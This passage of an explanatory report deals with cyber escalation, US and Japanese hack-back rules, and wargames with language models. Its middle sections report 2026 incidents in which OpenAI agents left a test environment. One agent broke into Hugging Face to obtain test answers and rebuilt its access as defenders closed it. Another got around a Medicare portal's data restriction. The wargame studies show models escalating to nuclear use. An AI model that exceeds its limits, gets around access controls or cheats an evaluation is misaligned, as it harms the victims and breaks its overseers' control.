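States have been hacking one another for decades, and no cyber operation is known to have started a war. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) describes two studies from 2019 which found that states very rarely intensify a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a conventional military one. It also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist then at the Hoover Institution, who wrote that researchers were coming to agree that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory and may be the opposite.

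In some crises, states have used cyber operations where they might have used force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia answered with economic threats and with attacks that overloaded websites. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States carried out a limited cyber operation instead of an air strike. The Atlantic Council cites both cases, which suggest that cyber operations can let leaders respond without killing anyone. Healey and Jervis compare this to a pressure release valve.

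Public opinion may restrain leaders too. Sarah Kreps and Schneider tested whether Americans care how an attack happens as well as how much harm it does. Their experiment, described in Schneider's 2018 presentation for the research company NSI, used nine imagined attacks on a US power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the result was economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Comparing responses to attacks with the same result shows the effect of the means alone.

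Respondents were less willing to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same consequences. They were reluctant to use force even if the cyberattack had killed thousands of people, according to an account of the results in Good Authority. The reason is unclear. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of covert attacks, cites research in which people had similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism, so a lack of fear probably does not explain the difference.

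The Monkey Cage (2018) reported another survey experiment, in which about 52% of 800 online respondents chose to calm a crisis, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted escalatory offensive action. These experiments measure what the public says about hypothetical attacks. Leaders have better information and different incentives, and real deaths might change public opinion quickly.

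Researchers have also argued that the nature of cyber operations can limit escalation. Lonergan argues in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that secrecy and deniability reduce the pressure on governments to retaliate, since leaders can pretend not to know who was responsible. Intelligence agencies may also prefer to keep using their access to a network rather than reveal it in an attack. War on the Rocks adds that cyber operations usually destroy less than conventional weapons, which makes them easier for the victim to tolerate.

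Lonergan makes an exception for intrusions that affect nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. A state that loses contact with its missiles might think an enemy is trying to disarm it. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* similarly argues that the risk is greatest when a cyber operation appears to weaken a state's ability to fight, especially during a war. However, its scenarios are hypothetical, and it describes them as unlikely.

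Some caution about the historical record is reasonable. Even if 300 known operations had led to no wars, each could still have had up to a 1% chance of starting one, by the rule of thumb used earlier for an agent's error rate. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) warns that recent wars have increasingly mixed conventional and cyber operations, and that such operations can affect both conventional and nuclear forces. That makes it harder for either side to treat cyber operations as a separate and less serious contest.

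Most of the operations in the record were also planned by people, and other people had time to think about them. That time helps only if someone uses it to reconsider. The two electricity companies' systems acted against each other for five minutes without anyone reconsidering, and the record contains few cases, if any, that show how such an exchange would end.

### Who may disrupt attackers in the United States and Japan?

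The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a federal crime, so until 2026 American companies could not legally hack back, meaning break into an attacker's systems. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) described a draft strategy that would enlist companies against foreign hackers. After the strategy came out in March 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that he was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns, CyberScoop reported. But on 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets selected companies carry out offensive operations for the government.

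The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows a vetted company to collect information from its customers or government agencies about a foreign criminal group, and then propose an operation. Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review each proposal and approve it in writing. The company then acts under federal supervision. It may secretly enter systems to gather information, or disrupt or destroy them. The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

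Hacking back outside the programme remains a crime (Mondaq, *White House Authorizes Private Sector To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*). The memorandum gives companies in the programme no new legal protections, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Program For Private Sector Cyber Operations*. In mid-October the government was still choosing people to lead the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

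The memorandum's rule on attribution is probably its most important one for conflict escalation. It treats a foreign group as criminal unless clear intelligence shows that the group is part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a foreign government's direction. A group whose government ties are uncertain is therefore a permitted target. For example, if 10 of 100 foreign hacking groups belong to governments and clear intelligence shows this for only 6, the other 4 are among the 94 permitted targets. Operations against a random half of those 94 groups would hit 2 state-run groups on average.

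The word "wholly" increases the risk, because a group that takes only some of its orders from a government is also a permitted target. Lohn notes that host governments may direct or influence criminal groups, and that some members are government hackers earning money on the side. If a company disrupts such a group believing it to be a gang of thieves, the host government may see an attack on its own people. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Private Sector Hackers* that rival states working with criminals could respond with more cyberattacks, including on the companies that take part.

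The programme can also create the uncertainty that Buchanan described. The memorandum defines surveillance operations to include collecting information for later disruptive operations. A foreign state that found such an intrusion would have good reason to see it as preparation for an attack. The limit on the use of force may not help much, because American officials would judge the likely effects beforehand, but the other state would decide for itself which threshold the operation had crossed.

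The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. According to Just Security, the administration is likely to be open to their use, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *License to Hack* that agents make an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits. The directors need to approve only the operation as a whole, so an agent could make thousands of decisions under a single approval. A company that discovers it has exceeded those limits must stop and report it at once. That rule works well when a person is watching the operation, but an agent may break into the wrong network and finish its work in a few minutes, before the company can stop it.

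The government keeps the formal power to decide whether to enter a foreign system, but companies gain influence over which targets it considers, and they may have a commercial interest in finding more of them. Companies also become visible as instruments of the state, so a Chinese or Russian network operator that detects a probe from a large American security company can no longer assume that the company is only protecting its customers. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources for defence 16 days after the memorandum. The timing alone does not show that the memorandum led to the revision.

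Japan has loosened its rules without giving companies the same role. Its Active Cyber Defense Law, which parliament passed in May 2025, lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter attackers' servers and neutralise threats. The Record describes this as a break with an approach that had closely followed Japan's pacifist constitution. In March 2026 the cabinet set 1 October as the start date, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). When officials detect signs of an imminent serious attack, they may act, for example by deleting harmful programs from a server. They therefore risk acting when no attack was coming, as well as targeting the wrong party.

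In Japan, private companies mainly have to cooperate and provide information. Operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents to the government, and the police or the Self-Defense Forces carry out any response (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*). As a result, few organisations can break into foreign systems, and another state can more easily tell whom to contact.

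Under both arrangements, the company's SOC remains part of the chain of decisions. An analyst who accepted an agent's mistaken verdict might once have isolated a laptop unnecessarily. If her company now reports the incident to the Japanese government, or sells the data to an American company that is looking for targets, the same mistake could help justify breaking into a computer abroad.

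## What did the AI-agent intrusions of 2026 show about attribution and response?

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For about a week afterwards, the company knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. Its position was much like that of the analysts at the two invented electricity companies, who had an accurate record of hostile acts but no explanation for them.

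The agents belonged to OpenAI and had left a test environment where the company was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. They broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

### How Hugging Face noticed and responded

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was already using a language model to triage its security data, and this system flagged the intrusion because several signals fitted together. The company then closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) later credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the intrusion, so AI agents may also have helped contain it.

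At Hugging Face, people may have reacted more slowly than the machines. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, but the intruder had reached its systems on Saturday 11 July. Among other improvements, it announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that an alert had waited for somebody to come back to work.

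Containment also took more than one attempt, because the agent rebuilt its access whenever the defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Isolating one machine is less effective when the intruder can return through another, so defenders have to find every way in before they can stop the intrusion.

To do that, they had to understand what the agent had done. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of its forensic work, which covers the period from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or just under 108 hours. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an interactive replay of the incident, puts the number of recovered actions at 17,613:

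17,613 / 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

The agent's pace varied a good deal. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), from the Italian company blog noze, gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, about 320 an hour, and 1,135 for the day before. The total also includes roughly two days that the agent spent on a third party's system, which it used as a base, before it entered Hugging Face.

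An analyst who spent one minute on each action in the log would need about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions led nowhere, so the analyst would spend most of that time on failures. Hugging Face instead used AI agents to analyse the whole log. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The only customer content the intruder had reached was a set of test solutions in five datasets, according to Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*.

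### Why commercial models refused to read the logs

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models accessed over the internet. It had to send them large amounts of real attack material, including the intruder's commands and exploit code. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

The filters' task was hard because an attacker who wants help with malicious code and an analyst who wants to know what that code did may send exactly the same text. Whether the request is acceptable depends on who is asking and why, and the text may contain no reliable evidence of either.

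The hospital's threshold for isolating a machine, C / (C + L), also applies to the provider's choice. C is now the harm of turning away a defender, and L is the harm prevented by refusing an attacker. The provider should refuse if the probability that the request comes from an attacker is above the threshold. If L is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A provider that was 95% sure it was dealing with a defender should still refuse, because the remaining 5% is above the threshold. The refusals therefore do not prove that the providers had set their filters badly, and Hugging Face itself said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

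But L depends on what else the attacker can use. If he can get nearly the same help from a model without such filters, a refusal only inconveniences him. If that reduces L to five times C, the threshold rises to 1/6, about 17%, and the provider should answer the same request. At Hugging Face the refusals hindered only the defenders, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test to measure their full ability.

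Providers can also lower p by checking in advance who their customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic do this through restricted programmes that offer their most capable models for security work, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the intrusion.

Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai developed it (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not have to leave the company. The university SOC whose agent drafted reports had also kept its model in-house, so an outside provider could not have blocked its requests mid-investigation.

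A model provider's refusal rules thus affect how well a team can defend itself, even though the team has no say in them. A SOC that relies on a commercial model should know how the model will respond to an actual attack. Tests on ordinary alerts may not reveal this, because most alerts contain nothing that a filter would block. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that response tools may fail when given real attack material. The hospital could test its agent on the logs of an old intrusion, including the malicious code.

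Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run in-house before an incident. That is easier for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting AI models, than for a regional hospital, which probably has neither the hardware nor the staff. The hospital might do better to apply for a provider's restricted programme, or to check that its outside security company already belongs to one.

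### Five days without a known attacker

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could describe the attacker's methods but not identify the attacker. The software seemed to be built on a tool for security research. The company did not know which model the software used, and said it could be either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. The public had no better explanation for five days. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still described an autonomous system with no known owner.

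| Date in July | Event | What Hugging Face knew about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | First recovered action, on a third party's system | Nothing |
| 11–13 | Intruder inside Hugging Face | An automated intruder, by the end of the response |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An AI agent, with model and owner unknown |
| 18–19 | OpenAI finds signs of the escape in its own records | No change |
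| 20 | The two companies compare what they have found | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI confirms this publicly | No change |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered the intrusion. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based largely on unnamed sources, OpenAI staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about the intrusion on or around 20 July. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

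*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Simon Willison, 2026) relies on a presentation that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. In this version, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the breach affected it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them after the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

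In both versions, OpenAI learned of its own part only after the victim had gone public. Reuters could not establish whether that disclosure prompted the search of the logs. If Willison's version is right, the attribution was unusually solid. The two companies had found the same credentials independently, so Hugging Face did not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

As far as the public record shows, investigators had not traced the agents to OpenAI by 20 July, and the attribution depended on OpenAI coming forward. Investigators might eventually have traced the agents without its help. OpenAI had strong reasons to come forward because the breach was already public and the FBI had been informed, but a foreign intelligence service in the same position would have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

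### What might a government have concluded?

The victim was a company, and it accused nobody. In the hypothetical case that follows, a government ministry suffers the same intrusion during a dispute with a neighbouring state.

The ministry would have seen a skilled and persistent intruder that worked through a weekend, used previously unknown flaws and hid behind other people's systems. Before 2026, an experienced investigator would probably have suspected a well-funded state. People familiar with the Hugging Face intrusion said that even a talented hacker would typically have needed a couple of weeks to do what the models did in hours, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Because a model can now supply this kind of skill, it is weaker evidence that a state was involved.

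The intruder took the solutions to an AI test, which would be of little use to a spy. This was the strongest clue to the intruder's identity. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much this clue might change the ministry's view.

| Explanation | Probability before the clue | Chance of the clue if this explanation is true | Probability after the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | 78% | 1% | 28% |
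| Criminals | 20% | 1% | 7% |
| An AI test that got out of control | 2% | 90% | 65% |

The clue makes an unlikely explanation the most likely one, but only if somebody has thought of it. A ministry that considered only states and criminals would have started about 80% sure that a state was responsible, and the clue would not have changed that, because stealing test solutions is equally odd for both. The two suggestions in Hugging Face's disclosure did not include a developer that had lost control of a test. An AI agent that chooses the culprit from a fixed list of known groups would make the same mistake as the classifier that has to give every new attack a familiar label.

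Some of the other evidence could have suggested sabotage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent had made all its destructive requests to the cloud system in a mode that only simulates actions. He took this as caution. A ministry that already expected an attack could have read the same log entries as a rehearsal for one, much as a state that finds a rival's hidden access may assume the worst about what the access is for.

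Identifying the attacker's model might not have helped with attribution either. Anyone can download the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and the American company under attack was using it for its defence. Yet some officials would have suspected China if the logs had shown that the intrusion was carried out with GLM-5.2.

The ministry could not have settled the matter by asking, either. From 9 July until at least 18 July, OpenAI could have denied responsibility in good faith. Sources told Reuters that the company runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A government could be just as unaware that its own agents had escaped. If it denied the intrusion and then admitted it days later, its neighbour might well conclude that it had lied in the denial and was lying again when it called the intrusion an accident.

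Breaking into the machines behind the intrusion would have made things worse. The agent operated from an environment that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI found that its models had also used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. A ministry that hacked back would have entered other victims' systems and might have destroyed the records that led to OpenAI.

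Hugging Face did not need to identify the attacker to stop it. The last recovered action dates from 13 July, a week before the company learned who was responsible. Once the intruder was out, a wrong guess about its identity could only do harm, and the company lost little by waiting a few more days for the answer. This supports the earlier argument that a defender who can contain an intrusion on its own network seldom has to act quickly against anyone else. The argument would be weaker if the ministry could not get the intruder out, or if the stolen data were about to be used against it.

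### The intrusion Australia did not notice

OpenAI's agents had already entered a government system by then. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had denied the agent some data, and the agent found a way around the restriction. The authorities did not discover the intrusion through an alarm.

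OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. It told the Australian government on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the event. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI sent its notice at 2:42 in the morning to a public email address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the impact "low", informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, who would have handled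 a dispute with another state, heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the notice identifying the responsible party reached the inbox.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and that his deputy, Richard Marles, compared its method to scaling a fence but described the impact as "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

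These statements, and the correspondence up to 19 September as Information Age describes it, contain no sign that officials suspected a foreign state. They had no reason to, because they learned of the intrusion and who was behind it from the same email. Their calm response is poor evidence of how a government would respond to an unexplained intrusion. According to OpenAI's email, the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. An analyst who found that file in July, with no email to explain it, could reasonably have wondered whether somebody was checking that they could return.

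The breach still had some effect on relations between states, though the dispute was about regulation and fell far short of retaliation. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that technology policy experts thought the breach might lead Australia to toughen its planned AI laws, which would add to existing strains with the United States over technology.

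Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He said the company had delayed its warning because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. An early warning may be wrong about the damage, but it can still save the victim from searching for a hostile attacker when there is none.

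Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was still searching some 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, which required AI running on about 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day.

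The known cases are a skewed sample because they come largely from a company that kept detailed records, looked through them and told the victims. Nobody knows how many similar intrusions remain undiscovered. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, but foreign intelligence services would not file reports under it. A government that found an unexplained intrusion would still have to consider that it could be a hidden state operation or an accident that a company had not yet noticed.

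## Do mixed teams make conflict more or less likely?

The intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare did not lead to retaliation, and in both cases OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. When nobody admits responsibility, the victim's analysts and their AI tools have to work out who attacked and why, and a government may act on their answer. A mixed team could plausibly help the government avoid a mistaken response, or help it make one sooner. Few experiments have tested people and machines working together in a crisis.

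### Two opposing arguments

The case that mixed teams reduce conflict escalation has four premises:

1. Governments are more likely to retaliate wrongly when they misjudge who attacked them or why.
2. A mixed team can collect and compare evidence faster than people alone, so officials know more when they decide.
3. It can also contain more attacks before they do serious damage, which leaves less to retaliate for.
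4. A person must still agree to any action outside the team's own network, and can refuse.

The response at Hugging Face supports the second and third premises. AI agents analysed the intruder's actions in hours, and the company had removed the intruder a week before it learned who was responsible. The fourth has some historical support. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that cyber operations between rival states have rarely escalated conflicts seriously, partly because human operators were in charge and states could pause, redirect or abort the operations.

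The opposite case also has four premises:

1. A mixed team produces conclusions and proposals faster than officials can examine them, and officials who fear another attack will feel pressure to keep up.
2. A machine's summary can make a weak attribution look certain.
3. Responsibility spreads along the chain. The analyst assumes that the agent has checked the evidence, the official assumes that the analyst has, and the minister assumes that the official has.
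4. People who are able to refuse therefore seldom do.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human supervision with a veto turns into rubber-stamping when machines act faster than people can think. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, by Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, raises the same concern about military systems that only give advice. It argues that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software can leave people with little influence over decisions that are formally theirs.

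The two cases contradict each other only about whether people will refuse. A team can collect evidence faster and also present it with too much confidence, so the overall effect on the likelihood of conflict depends on the size of each change.

Suppose a country suffers 100 serious intrusions a year. Its analysts contain 80 of them early, and officials consider retaliating for the other 20. In 10% of those cases, the proposed response would hit the wrong party, and officials stop half of these mistaken proposals. That leaves one wrongful response a year:

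20 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1

With AI, the analysts contain 90 intrusions, so officials consider only 10. But the AI's summaries overstate the evidence, which raises the share of mistaken proposals to 15%, and officials have less time and stop only 20% of them:

10 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.2

The number of cases has halved, but wrongful responses have become slightly more common. To keep wrongful responses at one a year, officials would have to stop at least a third of the mistaken proposals.

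These numbers are invented, and the available evidence about refusals comes from ordinary security work. Analysts at the university SOC rejected nearly half of the actions their agent proposed, while analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often missed attacks that the agent had marked as safe. Neither result shows how a minister would respond to a proposal to retaliate. Wargames come closer to that decision, but many of the best-known recent ones had no human players.

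### Language models in charge of countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. Each game lasted 14 simulated days and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war, and a separate model worked out the consequences.

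All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested became more aggressive early in the game. Arms races developed even from the neutral start, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some. A policy brief on the study from the research institute Stanford HAI adds that the most aggressive and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the sort the raters prefer.

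The models in that experiment included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so its results are dated. The finding that training made a difference may hold for longer than any of the rates. Instructions and settings can matter too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame.

Newer models were no more peaceful in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each of the 329 turns, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

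The table shows how far each model went, as a share of the 14 times it played a side.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or other signals | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to every rival, but with one it always used them and won 75% of its matches against the other models. This seems to support the argument that short deliberation is dangerous. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical games, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

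No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. A person who can decline would be valuable in a team with such a model, but only if that person is more willing to give way. Payne's games had no human players for comparison. The American wargame Proud Prophet, which was played by people, also ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*.

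The games also included accidents, in which the software sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the player who had made the move knew it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. These accidents would probably have done less harm if the model had been acting with restraint. Since some cyber agents will exceed their instructions, this is a reason to keep them well below what a government would tolerate.

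### Does the danger come from the model or from its goal?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results from their own wargame but at first did not get them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models made the decisions for Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long border dispute. In the first version, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

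League and Dawson suggest that the goal, rather than the model's own tendencies, may have caused the aggression. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's because the models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They do not claim to know which difference mattered. As a first priority, they recommend a few hundred runs with a single model, which could separate the two.

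They also say Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising their alert levels. The figures in the table imply that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 16 or more of the 21 games, so the rate of tactical use was still high.

If League and Dawson are right about goals, people may influence an agent most before it acts. A military unit might tell its agent to recover stolen hospital files "by any available means", or to limit the harm from the theft without leaving the unit's own network. The same model could respond very differently to these instructions, so whoever wrote the instruction would have shaped the outcome even if nobody approved each step. No experiment described here has tested this with cyber agents.

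Results from simulated crises may not carry over to real ones. Models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that games between models reveal little about nuclear conflicts under human control, which they still consider the likely kind.

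### Experts and models in the same scenario

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, by giving both the same simulated crisis. The experts advised the US president about a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia.

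GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. A single model simulated each whole team, including its discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts.

The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and more cautious in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless the Chinese fired first. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon to choose targets, and GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. All three models are now old, and newer ones would probably choose differently.

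The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another, and Lamparth and colleagues describe their discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Making every adviser a pacifist, or every adviser an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change the team's choices. A government that asked one model to play five advisers might therefore hear no objections and mistake a single opinion for a consensus.

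Another surprising result was that telling the models to avoid escalation, as the last of three priorities, did not make them more restrained. The president told the teams to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire. The first priority may have influenced the models most.

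The experts showed no significant response to being told that the AI weapon was accurate or that its crew was well trained. Each comparison had about 24 teams per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that people will adjust how much they rely on a machine when told how reliable it is.

Since the experts and the models never played together, the experiment cannot show what either would have done with the other's advice.

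### When players set their machines' freedom

People and machines did act on the same side in an earlier game at RAND, an American research organisation. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that the players gave their systems different degrees of autonomy during the conflict, partly to signal resolve, and that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

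The fighting spread until it killed people, and from then on it was "a different game", Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Wong added that the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

This was one exploratory game, played before today's language models existed. The players also chose the settings themselves, so a side that had already decided to take a hard line may have given its machines more freedom for that reason. The machines' freedom would then be a result of the conflict as well as a cause. Separating the two would require assigning the settings at random.

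In the RAND game, players used their machines' autonomy as a threat, a danger that a comparison of error rates would miss. They acted much like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. A government could try the same thing by announcing that its cyber agents may now retaliate without approval. But a rival cannot see the software's settings, so it might not believe that announcement, or a later one that people are back in charge. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

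### What people did with a machine's advice in military experiments

The largest of these tests of people advised by a machine is reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). In two experiments, a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions with a close copy of a real AI system that helps choose targets. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust the system, especially when an attack was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations made them less reluctant to rely on it.

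That result is good evidence that people can decline, because they were most sceptical when the potential harm was greatest. It also suggests that explanations could weaken this safeguard when the advice is wrong. But distrust does not always lead to restraint, since an officer who distrusts the machine may also ignore its warning that there are civilians in a building.

In a different set of experiments, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The participants seemed to trust what they could perceive for themselves. A soldier can look at a vehicle and reject an AI system's identification of it, but officials responding to a cyberattack can't see the intrusion directly. They rely on logs recorded by other software and a summary that an AI system may have written. They may therefore be much less likely than soldiers to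 resist bad advice.

In two other exercises, AI was on the opposing side. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran randomised crisis games that varied how far a rival power had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies. This is some evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI is not dangerous in itself. In a November 2025 game, an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés, but the purpose, according to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), was to test whether the system could imitate a state credibly.

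None of these experiments compared how mixed and all-human cyber teams decide whether to retaliate. Mistaken recommendations may be uncommon, so a good comparison would have to be large. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, as in the invented country, would take roughly 700 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. The Israeli study shows that researchers can recruit that many people, though they probably couldn't recruit that many ministers.

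### Three forecasts for conflict between states

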